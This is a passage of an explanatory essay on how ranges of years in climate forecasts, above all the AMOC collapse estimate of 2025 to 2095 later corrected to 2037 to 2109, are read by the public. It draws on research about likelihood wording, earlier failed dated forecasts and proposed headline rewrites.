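The Ditlevsens' corrected paper gives a 95% range of 2037 to 2109 and a 66% range of 2048 to 2082, both from the same calculation. Without the percentages, many readers would probably think the 2048 to 2082 range came from more confident scientists, although the collapse is more likely to fall outside it. By the same reasoning, Smolders and colleagues' 27-year range would look better informed, but its narrowness is the hardest part of their result to believe.

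Stating the probability of a range can prevent this. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people considered a wide range with 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with 50%. In their own experiments, people saw ranges without probabilities, as in the publisher's press release.

A wide range doesn't always reduce trust in scientists, either. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read only that the sea would rise by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, or a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot. The share of people who put high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher with both cases than with the single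 estimate. According to Teigen, people trusted the worst case alone less than the complete range.

This seems to contradict Løhre and colleagues, but their participants compared a wide range with a narrow one, whereas Howe's each read a single forecast, as someone reading one newspaper story would. If Howe's result carries over to dates, the Ditlevsens' range could have made readers trust them more, as long as both ends and the central estimate were reported together. A headline with only "as early as 2025" gives just the worst case.

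Half of the people in Howe's experiment also read that storm surges could make the effects of sea-level rise worse "in unpredictable ways". In this group the gain in trust disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. This is a problem for anyone writing about the AMOC, because the main doubt about the Ditlevsens' forecast, that the model itself may be wrong, is also one that nobody can quantify. Explaining that doubt might lose some readers' trust, but leaving it out would give them a false idea of how much scientists know.

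Trust can also rise while understanding falls, or the reverse. A systematic review by Kause (2021) concludes that people understand uncertain climate findings better when they learn why the findings are uncertain, and when a range includes both the lower and upper numbers.

### "Could" and "as early as"

In an experiment that Teigen describes, people completed sentences about 100 batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test. They completed "a battery *can* last" with 3.5 hours, the top of the range, even though very few of the batteries had lasted that long. For "will" they chose 1.5 hours, and for "likely" they chose the middle of the range.

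Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same with climate forecasts. In five experiments, in Norwegian and English, participants saw graphs and statements about future warming, sea-level rise and related changes. They used "can", "could", "may" and "possible" for the highest values, however improbable those were. Yet they believed that an outcome that "can" happen has a substantial chance of occurring. A writer may therefore use "could" for an outcome at the edge of the forecast, and readers may think it has a substantial chance of occurring.

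In these examples, the word described the highest number. With dates, it isn't obvious which end of the range it would describe, since 2095 is the higher number but 2025 is the more alarming year. The headlines used "as early as", which pointed readers to 2025. A reader who then interprets "could" in the usual way will think a collapse in 2025 is fairly likely, although the chance on the original curve was 0.7%.

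People can believe the worst number in a range even when they know the best estimate. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an older experiment in which Johnson and Slovic told members of the American public about a chemical in drinking water. The most likely risk of cancer was 1 in a million, but it could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half of the participants thought the highest figure was the correct one. Readers who interpreted the AMOC forecast this way would expect a collapse in 2025, even after reading that the central estimate was mid-century.

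Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019), in *Framing Climate Uncertainty*, studied how people describe a range as well as how they read one. They told 512 Americans that winter rain and snowfall in London would probably increase by between 3% and 33%, with 15% most likely. Participants then chose how to describe the top of the range to a friend, saying either that precipitation "could have increased by as much as" 33% or that it was "very unlikely to have increased more than" 33%. People who thought the effects would be severe were more likely to choose "as much as". The choice was also linked to their politics and environmental values.

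In a second study, 385 other people each read one of the two phrases. Those who read "could have increased by as much as" thought the change was more severe. For the AMOC, the matching phrases would be "could collapse as early as 2025" and "very unlikely to collapse before 2025". Both describe the low end of the original range, but by analogy the first would worry readers more.

When a phrase gives only one limit, people also infer how far the range extends beyond it. Teigen points out that a listener who hears "at least 1.5 degrees" expects something close to that, perhaps 1.7, because a speaker who had 4 degrees in mind would have used a higher limit. This inference follows from the general rule that people in conversation give as much information as they can, but it hasn't had much direct testing. If it holds for dates, the publisher's "any time from 2025 onwards" would make readers think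 of the late 2020s, although half of the probability on the original curve comes after 2050.

### "Unlikely"

Writers can avoid "could" by using the IPCC's scale of likelihood words, but Teigen concludes that tests of such scales often find large gaps between the official meanings and what readers understand. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built alternative scales based on how people already use such words. People understood these better than the scales used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence services.

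Other researchers found the problem less severe. In *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, participants matched most of the IPCC's likelihood phrases to roughly the right probabilities, though several wanted the percentages printed beside the words. The same paper cites earlier work in which people took a likelihood word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. Readers would then take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes the loss of the AMOC than when it describes a milder event.

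"Unlikely" is also a problem because it directs attention to reasons why something won't happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, compared it with positive phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 481 British residents answered questions about one of the two phrases, including which sea-level rise on a graph of model results it fitted.

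| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that people gave the phrase | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

People gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability, yet used it for outcomes that did not appear on the graph. Most of them had read the graph correctly, and they were just as likely to choose such an outcome as those who had misread it.

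For the AMOC, the original curve gave a 26% chance of crossing the threshold before 2040, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. If someone had told the public that a crossing before 2040 was unlikely, many people might have concluded that the researchers had ruled it out. Some would also have guessed that scientists disagreed about it. Scientists did disagree, but the word "unlikely" wasn't evidence of that, because the IPCC uses it for probability.

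The effect of the choice of phrase on how worried people are is less clear. In an experiment with 802 people, forecasts of 3°C of warming caused about the same concern whether they used "unlikely", "a small probability" or "10–33%". In another, with 873 people, positive wording about a rise in temperature did cause more concern. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer-game study in which players were less likely to leave an area when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". For a country deciding whether to prepare for a collapse of the AMOC, that effect on action may matter more than how concerned people say they are.

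### Alarm and dismissal

A date in a headline can affect someone for weeks. *In Search of Manifestations and Imaginations of the Climate Crisis* follows one person's online diary. In November 2018, three weeks after reading on CNN that the planet had "only until 2030" to stem catastrophic climate change, the diarist wrote that the shock had not worn off. The diarist added that civilisations rise and fall, and "We are very likely next." This is one person's reaction, so it doesn't show how often a date causes this kind of alarm.

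*Climate change risk perception in the USA* suggests that frequent talk of distant dates such as 2050 and 2100 could instead make climate change look like a problem for the future. Readers who noticed only the 2095 in the Ditlevsens' range could have put the collapse aside for that reason. The evidence for this effect is weak, though, and Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues found no significant difference in concern when they compared near and distant dates.

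Which end of a range people notice probably depends on what they already believe. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (*Seeing What You Want to See*, 2017) found that people's motives affect which values they consider likely inside a vague range. According to the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, being good with numbers did not remove the effect, but a graph of the correct distribution weakened it. In the larger experiment by Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues, political party and ideology were strongly linked to concern, while the wording made no detectable difference. So the same range may confirm one reader's fears and another's doubts, even if both read the numbers correctly.

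The 2025 correction gave sceptical readers another reason to dismiss the forecast. In the five studies in *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015), experts revised the probability of an event such as a landslide or an earthquake. People expected the next revision to go in the same direction, so two forecasts were enough for them to see a trend. The effect persisted in *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) when people thought about the forecast more carefully.

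These revisions were to probabilities, but the same expectation would be natural with a range of years. Someone who learns that 2025 to 2095 has become 2037 to 2109 may expect it to move later again, and conclude that the collapse will always be a few decades off. The Ditlevsens moved the dates because of a mistake in their code, which doesn't help predict the direction of the next change. A reader who made the same inference in July 2023, after seeing the start move from 2034 in the preprint to 2025 in the published paper, would have expected the next version to start even earlier, but it started in 2037.

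## How have earlier dated forecasts turned out?

Dated forecasts have been both too early and too late. The world will probably reach 1.5°C of warming about ten years before the middle of the IPCC's 2018 range. Arctic summer ice has lasted past the dates when some scientists said it would disappear, and an earthquake forecast to hit California before 1993 came in 2004. In all three cases the forecasters assumed that something would keep changing at a steady rate, as the Ditlevsens did for the AMOC.

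### Warming of 1.5°C

The claim that the world had "12 years" left came from the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), which gave 2030 to 2052 as the likely range for reaching 1.5°C at the current rate of warming. According to Meinshausen, Nicholls and Forster (2021, *We are not reaching 1.5ºC earlier than previously thought*), the IPCC extended the recent warming trend in a straight line, which reached 1.5°C around 2040. Several lines of evidence supported 2030 as the start of the range, but apparently only one supported 2052 as the end.

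The latest estimates are much closer to the start of the IPCC's range. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C takes about five years, so they expect warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. Two other recent studies, summarised by ten Brinke (2026) in *Global warming less than 1.5 °C is already a thing of the past*, put the crossing in 2028 and 2029, before the IPCC's range begins.

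The 2018 range was late partly because the IPCC started from too low a temperature. Forster and colleagues recalculated the warming up to 2017 with newer data and methods and got about 0.1°C more than the IPCC had. At the rate of warming then, about 0.2°C per decade, that difference equals five years of warming. Warming has also sped up, largely because countries have cut air pollution that had been cooling the planet. The IPCC's forecast applied only if the rate stayed the same, so the low starting point was an error in the forecast but the speed-up was not.

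A supplementary table in the same IPCC report contained a better estimate. Across 37 low-emissions scenarios, it put the date when warming would reach 1.5°C at around 2035. Scenarios allow for changes in emissions and air pollution, which a straight-line projection does not. The IPCC used scenarios for the main estimate in its 2021 report, and most of them reached 1.5°C in the early 2030s.

Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring service, also extends the current warming trend to estimate when it will reach 1.5°C, and updates the date regularly. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the date was March 2045, according to SciDev.Net's *World on track to breach 1.5C target by 2030* (2026). By early 2025, it was September 2029, according to Magzter's *World will breach 1.5C by Sept 2029 if trend continues*. The first date left 29 years from 2015, but 14 now looks closer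 to the truth. Copernicus warns that its date "should not be interpreted as a forecast", though most people would probably read it as one.

Warming hasn't officially crossed 1.5°C yet. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and 2026 is virtually certain to be as well, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). But a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, has added to this year's heat. The IPCC uses 20-year averages instead of single years and dates the crossing to the middle of the 20 years, so a crossing in 2030 couldn't be confirmed this way until about 2040.

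Forster and colleagues give a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C for human-caused warming in 2025. At today's rate, warming would cross 1.5°C in 2040 if the low end is right, and has already crossed it if the high end is right. A crossing in 2029 wouldn't strictly refute the 2018 forecast, because "likely" leaves up to a one in three chance of a date outside the range.

In this case, journalists who reported only the first year of the range came closer to the latest estimates than those who reported the middle. That doesn't make the first year a good guide in general. The IPCC had more evidence for 2030 than for 2052, but 2025 was at the improbable early end of the range the Ditlevsens calculated.

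### An ice-free Arctic summer

Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when it has less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice. After a record melt in 2007, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School projected ice-free summers by 2013, and suggested that this might be "too conservative". In 2012 he and his colleagues extended the recent loss of ice volume in a straight line and projected an ice-free summer in 2016, plus or minus three years.

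Arctic sea ice has shrunk more slowly than forecast. Its smallest extent in 2026 was 4.60 million square kilometres, on 12 September, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) in *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). That is more than four times the ice-free limit. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, reports that the typical yearly minimum has fallen by 34% since the early 1980s but shows no significant trend since 2007. The forecasters were right that the ice was shrinking, since the 20 lowest minimums on record are those of the last 20 years, but they wrongly assumed that the fastest losses would continue.

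Current forecasts give later dates and much wider ranges. In its 2021 report, the IPCC found that the Arctic will likely be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050, whatever happens to emissions. In *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030* (2024), Céline Heuzé and Alexandra Jahn studied the first ice-free day, which can come years before the first ice-free month. Across the climate models they used, it came anywhere from three years after conditions like those of 2023 to after 2100.

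The first possible year was therefore 2026, which has now passed. Heuzé and Jahn described such an early date as unlikely, so its passing is weak evidence against the models, just as the lack of a collapse in 2025 was weak evidence against the Ditlevsens' forecast.

Fabius Maximus (2019), a blog critical of alarming climate forecasts, still cites the 2013 date as a failure. It also criticizes a scientist for saying in 2018 that ice-free summers could come "as soon as in 20 to 40 years". The blog predicts that her forecast will become famous if she is right and be forgotten by everyone if she is wrong. The complaint about vague wording is fair, but the 2013 date shows that people also remember forecasts because they failed. Judging climate science by the forecasts one happens to remember therefore gives a distorted record.

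### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near the small town of Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. They came 22 years apart on average, which suggested another around 1988. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast with 95% confidence that the next one would come before 1993. It was the first earthquake prediction that the US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved, and the government filled the area with instruments to record the event. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the forecast period ended.

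The forecast rested on three assumptions, according to a working group that NEPEC set up to review it:

- Stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate.
- The same patch of the fault breaks each time, once the stress reaches a certain level.
- Each earthquake releases the same amount of stress.

If all three assumptions held, the earthquakes would come at equal intervals. The actual gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The 1934 earthquake came too soon to fit this pattern, so Bakun and Lindh left it out when they calculated the date. Without it, the gap between 1922 and 1966 is 44 years, or two gaps of 22, and the record looks almost regular. The working group concluded that this model had allowed them to ignore the 1934 earthquake and so to give too small an uncertainty.

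If the five gaps between earthquakes, including the two irregular ones, vary at random around their average in a bell curve, the 95% range for the next earthquake extends 22 years either side of 1988 instead of five. That range runs from 1966 to 2010, which includes 2004. It is nearly useless for planning, but five gaps are too few to support a much narrower one.

The assumption that the earthquakes recur at regular intervals failed, and the 1934 earthquake had already contradicted it when Bakun and Lindh made the forecast. At least one of the three conditions behind that assumption must have been false. The Ditlevsens' equation for the AMOC also has a steady push towards a fixed threshold, and they had no past collapses to test it against.

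*The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out another mistake. The 95% range left a 2.5% chance at each end, but by 1985 it was clear that the earthquake hadn't come early. Putting the whole 5% at the late end would have brought the deadline forward to October 1991, so the forecast had failed more than a year before most people thought it had.

NEPEC's working group had collected estimates of about 10% a year, and these were a better guide after the deadline passed. At that rate, there was about a 29% chance of no earthquake between the start of 1993 and September 2004, so the wait was not unusually long.

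Scientists disagreed about how to judge the Parkfield earthquake forecast even after the earthquake came in 2004. CISN, California's earthquake monitoring network, says the timing "clearly failed", but treats the 2004 event as the magnitude 6 earthquake that people had been waiting for. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it differed in character from the predicted one, and that a simple baseline assumption was enough to expect it. They also consider the forecast too vague to count as a proper prediction, although the United States Geological Survey (USGS) describes it as unusually precise about place, time and size. An AMOC forecast could lead to the same kind of dispute, because people use "collapse" to mean several different events.

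### Forecasts of catastrophe

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates given in 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 predictions were wrong. Fischbeck said another problem was that so many of the forecasters "never admitted to any uncertainty about the date", as quoted in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a blog's copy of the study's announcement. He and Rode argue that repeated failures make the public less willing to believe the next warning.

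The count is weaker evidence about scientific forecasts than it seems. The list includes predictions by non-scientists, and Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. Predictions that mentioned uncertainty also had a smaller presence online, so the failures people remember are probably the most confident ones, often made by people without scientific training. A record of single dates without margins of error also can't show how often outcomes fall within scientists' 95% ranges.

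Rode and Fischbeck note that a record of apocalyptic forecasts can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. This is true of forecasts that civilisation will end, but oceanographers would still be there to measure an AMOC collapse, so a record of AMOC forecasts could in principle include successes.

Most of the evidence on whether false alarms destroy trust comes from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*) found that tornadoes in the United States kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false alarms. In a survey of tornado-prone regions, Ripberger and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought the weather service raised many false alarms trusted it less. So did people who thought it had missed tornadoes, which suggests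 that forecasting an event too late can also reduce trust.

Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect on how people responded to warnings. Dow and Cutter (1998, *Crying Wolf*) asked residents of the Carolina coast about two hurricanes in the same summer. An unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether they left for the second. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast did.

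Rode and Fischbeck's worry is therefore reasonable but not well established for climate forecasts. Someone in Oklahoma may get several tornado warnings a year from the same office and can learn how reliable it is. But dated climate warnings come rarely, from many different people, about events decades away. A reader may lose trust in all of them after one failure, or may have forgotten the forecast by the time its date passes.

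### Scoring one range

A stated confidence of 95% is a claim about many forecasts, so one result is a limited test of it. Suppose someone suspects that a forecaster's 95% ranges contain the true date only half the time. A hit on the next forecast would be 1.9 times as probable if the true rate is 95% as it would be if the rate is 50%. A miss would be ten times as probable if the rate is 50%. The missed Parkfield forecast was therefore fairly strong evidence against the method behind it, but a success would have been weak evidence for it.

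Even ten forecasts may not be enough to show whether a forecaster's 95% ranges are reliable. If the ranges are right only 80% of the time, the forecaster still has a 38% chance of missing at most once in ten.

The failed forecasts give a rough idea of how large the errors can be. The table compares each miss with the margin the forecasters gave on that side of their central date.

| Forecast | Central date | Margin given | Latest or actual date | Size of the miss |
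|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C of warming (2018) | about 2040 | 10 years | about 2030 | 1 margin |
| Ice-free Arctic summer (2012) | 2016 | 3 years | not by 2026 | more than 3 margins |
| Parkfield earthquake (1985) | 1988 | 5 years | 2004 | more than 3 margins |

If the Ditlevsens' corrected estimate were off by three times its margin of error, the tipping time could be anywhere from the recent past to almost 2200. This is a warning about how wide an honest range might be, not a new estimate, because it rests on only three cases, two of which are well known precisely because they failed. A fair record would include every dated range that scientists have published, even the unremarkable ones that turned out right.

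Very wide ranges have the opposite problem, because almost nothing can prove them wrong. Meinshausen and colleagues report that one climate scientist summed up the IPCC's 2021 range for reaching 1.5°C with very low emissions as between "now and never". They considered the range unrealistically wide, since scientists could already be confident that warming wasn't crossing 1.5°C that year.

Rode and Fischbeck suggest building a track record with smaller forecasts that people can check sooner. That would be difficult with the Ditlevsens' method. In their fitted model, the typical swing in the fingerprint grows from 0.29°C in 2020 to about 0.31°C in 2030. Ten years of measurements couldn't confirm that increase, because chance alone would change the measured swing by more than 0.02°C.

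## How should a range of years be worded?

Anyone reporting a range of years should lead with the central estimate, name the event and give the main condition. If the range is unreliable, as the one for the AMOC seems to be, it is better to leave out the years and say that a collapse is possible but nobody can date it. Scientists disagree about whether the public should have heard a date.

### Whether to publish a date

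Morr and colleagues found that the Ditlevsens' method can give dates thousands of years apart. They concluded that nobody should give the public or policymakers a specific time frame, because people could mistake it for "reliable or actionable knowledge". They don't object to warnings, and they still call for immediate action on climate change. For a sound forecast, they say, forecasters would need to start from stated priors and test how much the answer changes with other priors and models.

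It isn't clear what a researcher who has calculated a date should do with it. The Ditlevsens' paper is free to read, so journalists could have found the range without a press release. Morr and colleagues also publish several ranges, but only to show how unreliable the method is.

A month after the Ditlevsens' paper came out, Stefan Rahmstorf (2023) argued in *The AMOC* for taking it seriously. In his view, we want to be sure that the AMOC won't tip this century, so we don't need to be sure that it will. He asks whether people would live below a dam with a one in ten chance of breaking. He then supposes that experienced scientists find the dam almost certain to break, with only the date in doubt, and thinks the villagers would be foolish to ignore the study because some people had questioned its assumptions.

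Rahmstorf wrote that even a 40% chance that the Ditlevsens are right would be a major change from the IPCC's earlier figure of less than 10%. The 2025 correction hardly affects this argument, because on either illustrative curve, someone who gives the study a 40% chance of being right ends up with a risk of just under 40% this century. The result depends far more on the 40% itself, and the work of Morr and colleagues is a good reason to lower that figure.

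On the blog RealClimate (2024), Rahmstorf set an even higher standard. He wants scientists to rule out a collapse with 99.9% probability, since a definite warning would come too late to act on. No study is likely to meet that standard soon, because the uncertainty about the models is much larger than 0.1%. So in practice he is arguing for emissions cuts whatever the next study finds.

Thierry (2026), in a thread on Bluesky, attributes the disagreement to the different roles of journals and governments. Journals set a high bar because they decide whether a claim is proven, while governments decide whether to prepare for a danger, and missing one does much more harm than a false alarm. A smoke alarm set to ring only when a fire was 95% certain would miss fires, while a more sensitive one would go off when someone made toast.

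Thierry's example is a preprint by Caesar and Rahmstorf (2026), *The AMOC is weakening*, which concludes that several lines of evidence together strongly support a slowdown due to global warming. Two reviewers disagreed, one of them urged rejection, and the editor advised against resubmitting. Thierry points out that researchers usually assume nothing is changing and test whether the data rule that out. Twenty years of direct measurements don't rule it out, but they don't rule out the decline that climate models predict either. Finding "no significant trend" therefore doesn't mean that the AMOC is stable.

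These are good arguments for warning people about the AMOC, but none of them requires naming a year. Signs of danger can justify a warning without a prediction of when a collapse would happen. Morr and colleagues could accept nearly everything that Rahmstorf and Thierry want governments to do.

Giving a date draws attention, as the Ditlevsens' forecast did, and could tell people roughly how long they have to prepare. The time to prepare would be more valuable, since a country replacing its heating systems would like to know whether it has 30 years or 300. But the temperature record can't settle that, so a date for the AMOC mostly adds attention. It seems reasonable to publish such a calculation in a journal, next to results from other models and data, and to keep the year out of the press release.

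Max Rietkerk, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Detlef van Vuuren took up the subject in a 2026 article in the journal *Climatic Change*, *Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility*. In July they published a correction removing their remark that Boers and colleagues were still making a mistaken claim about early-warning signals. Boers and colleagues were writing about systems whose response is strictly proportional, but Rietkerk and colleagues had taken them to mean systems whose resting place moves in proportion to the push. Both groups agree that recovery can slow down in the second type of system, which can lead to false alarms.

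So a warning based on these signals should mention that it could be a false alarm. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* calls for better tests of whether a tipping point exists.

### Proposals for the IPCC and others

In 2019 the IPCC judged a collapse this century "very unlikely", with medium confidence, and about as likely as not by 2300 if emissions are high. The blog post *Don't panic about the Atlantic just yet* (2023) quotes Rahmstorf's objection that "very unlikely" can mean a risk of almost 10%, which doesn't reassure him.

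The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found a similar problem with the label "low-probability". In its report on tipping points, it warned that people often take the label to mean a high probability that the event won't happen, and so leave it out of climate policy. If the risk is 9%, they are right that there is a 91% chance of avoiding the event, but they are wrong to ignore how bad it would be.

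Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points*, propose that the IPCC assess tipping points together with IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, within a decade. They think clear public statements depend on scientists first agreeing through a formal process. Their example is the global carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. Scientists first published the idea around 2009, and by 2013 they agreed on it firmly enough to defend it against strong resistance from some policymakers.

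The AMOC may take longer, because experts still disagree about whether it will tip under realistic warming. An assessment could at least state that disagreement in words journalists can quote. But in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the IPCC will publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

The term "tipping point" also needs a clearer definition. The IPCC defines it as a threshold, but many scientists now use it for the event of tipping. With the next IPCC report in mind, Börner and Dijkstra propose that a change should count as a tipping event only if the new state lasts at least as long as the change itself took. If the AMOC took 50 to 100 years to shut down, scientists would have to wait another 50 to 100 years to confirm that it had tipped. The definition is therefore useful for classifying what happened in a simulation,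 but not for issuing warnings.

The organisers of the June 2026 workshop also ask researchers to define their terms precisely and use them consistently. MacGilchrist and colleagues report a debate over whether scientists should agree on one threshold for "collapse" while they understand the circulation so poorly. Until they agree, every forecast should state its own definition, such as a flow below 6 sverdrups.

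### Warnings without a range of years

One alternative is to give a probability by a stated year, such as "a 4% chance of crossing the threshold before 2040". The 4% comes from the illustrative curve for the corrected range. This wording has no first year for a headline writer to pick out.

But a percentage can look more precise than it is. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) sets out to estimate the probability of a collapse for a given emissions scenario and period, because existing estimates are poor. The paper mentions ten climate model runs, two of which ended in a lasting collapse. One might estimate a 20% risk from these, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%, even if the model is perfect.

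Scientists can also state the risk at a given level of warming, as a Potsdam Institute release does in its title, *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026). This wording focuses attention on warming, which people can control, and the forecast won't seem wrong just because a date has passed. It also suits a risk that grows steadily. Elisabeth Gilmore, who wrote the critique of tipping-point language with Robert Kopp, told SciTechDaily that "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse".

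But anyone can turn a warming level back into a year. At the current rate of warming, the world would reach the bottom of the estimated range for the AMOC's threshold, 1.4°C, in 2026, the central estimate, 4°C, in about 2122, and the top, 8°C, in about 2270. A journalist could therefore write "as early as 2026". Giving a warming level also assumes that the threshold is fixed, which is doubtful in light of the simulations by van Westen and colleagues.

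A forecast can also describe the consequences of a collapse without giving years or probabilities. Besides the colder winters and shifting rains, Rahmstorf lists more storms in north-western Europe, extra sea-level rise, especially on the American Atlantic coast, and a probable collapse of ecosystems in the northern Atlantic. Planners can use such a list without knowing the date. According to Thierry, Iceland has already named an AMOC collapse as a threat to national security. The Global Tipping Points Report 2025 recommends a similar approach. It rejects, for tipping points, the grids on which many organisations plot each risk's probability against its damage, partly because the uncertainty is too large. Planners could rate the probability of an AMOC collapse at almost any level, depending on which study they trust. The report instead suggests risk registers, which translate changes in the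 climate into terms that policymakers already use.

The weakness of a scenario is that readers have to guess how likely it is. Some will treat it as a forecast and others as fiction. Its details also depend on how much the world has warmed by the time of the collapse.

The remaining option is to say that the date is unknown and the risk isn't negligible. Rahmstorf compares the situation to sailing in uncharted waters, where the crew know there are rocks below the surface but not where they are. In October 2024, scientists from 15 countries warned in an open letter that the world had greatly underestimated the risk, according to Slashdot's *'We Don't Know Where the Tipping Point Is'*. A forum thread, *Floods, Fires, and Heat Domes (the climate change thread) (Part 2)*, quotes them as calling the passing of the tipping point "a serious possibility already in the next few decades".

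A warning that collapse is a "serious possibility" doesn't become wrong when someone finds an error in a computer program. But it is vague, because one reader may take the phrase to mean 10% and another 60%. For the AMOC it is still the best starting point, because it doesn't go beyond what scientists know. Adding a few consequences of a collapse gives readers a reason to care, and saying that less warming means less risk gives them something to do.

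### Rewriting "as early as 2025"

The Guardian's headline in July 2023 was "Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests". The table gives alternatives for the original range, for the corrected range, and for an editor who trusts neither.

| Case | Headline | Line below the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | Atlantic currents could start to collapse around mid-century, study suggests | The estimate, 2025 to 2095 with 95% confidence, assumes that emissions keep rising. Other scientists doubt the method. |
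| Corrected range | Atlantic currents could start to collapse in second half of century, corrected study suggests | After fixing an error in their code, researchers now favour 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109, if emissions keep rising. Other scientists doubt the method. |
| Range not trusted | Scientists cannot say when, or whether, Atlantic currents will collapse | A collapse would make winters in northern Europe much colder. Cutting emissions would reduce the risk. |

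The headline for the original range replaces "Gulf Stream", which was the wrong current, with "Atlantic currents". It says "start to collapse" because the range is for the tipping time. The biggest change is the date, which moves from 2025 to mid-century. Readers take "could" to mean a substantial chance, which is about right for the middle of the range, so the word can stay with the new date. The new headline is 17 characters longer than the old one, which an editor could probably accept.

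"Mid-century" no longer fits the corrected range, which has a central estimate of 2065. "In the 2060s" would be too precise, since only about 21% of the probability on the illustrative curve falls in that decade, while about 77% falls between 2050 and 2100. The word "corrected" and the mention of the code explain to readers who remember 2025 why the date has moved.

The headline for the untrusted range has no year and no "study suggests" because it describes what scientists know in general. It needs "or whether" because "Scientists cannot say when Atlantic currents will collapse" would imply that the collapse is certain. The line below gives the consequences so that readers don't take the uncertainty as a reason to relax. The article should still include the years 2037 to 2109 and the reasons for doubting them, because readers will come across those years elsewhere.

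A newspaper that distrusts a date shouldn't put it in a headline just because the alternative is dull. An editor might fairly object that the alternative contains no news, and that headline would suit a story about new doubts over the method better than one about the Ditlevsens' paper.

### Checking a range

You can catch most of the mistakes people made in reading "2025 to 2095" by asking five questions. The answers below use the Ditlevsens' corrected range and, where it helps, the competing range of 2037 to 2064 from Smolders and colleagues.

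- Which event is the range for? Both ranges are for the crossing of the threshold, although both papers have "collapse" in the title. If an article doesn't make this clear, look for words such as "tipping" or "begin" in the study's abstract.
- What is the level of confidence? The Ditlevsens give a 95% range, while the one from Smolders and colleagues runs from 10% to 90%, so it covers only 80%. On the illustrative curve, an 80% range for the Ditlevsens' estimate would be about 2045 to 2091. That makes it 46 years wide, not 72, and it is the fairer figure to compare with the 27 years of the rival range.
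- Where is the centre? It is 2065 for the Ditlevsens and 2050 for Smolders and colleagues. If an article gives only the two ends, the year halfway between them is a rough substitute. It will often be too late, because ranges like this tend to stretch further on the late side. For the Ditlevsens' range it is 2073.
- What does the range assume? For a climate forecast, the first thing to look for is the path of emissions. It also helps to ask whether the method could have given the answer "never", which the Ditlevsens' method could not.
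- Which version is it? The journal's own page for a paper is the place to look for a correction. For the Ditlevsens' estimate, the first year of the range identifies the version: 2034 for the preprint, 2025 for the paper as first published and 2037 for the corrected paper. The date of an article is a poor guide.
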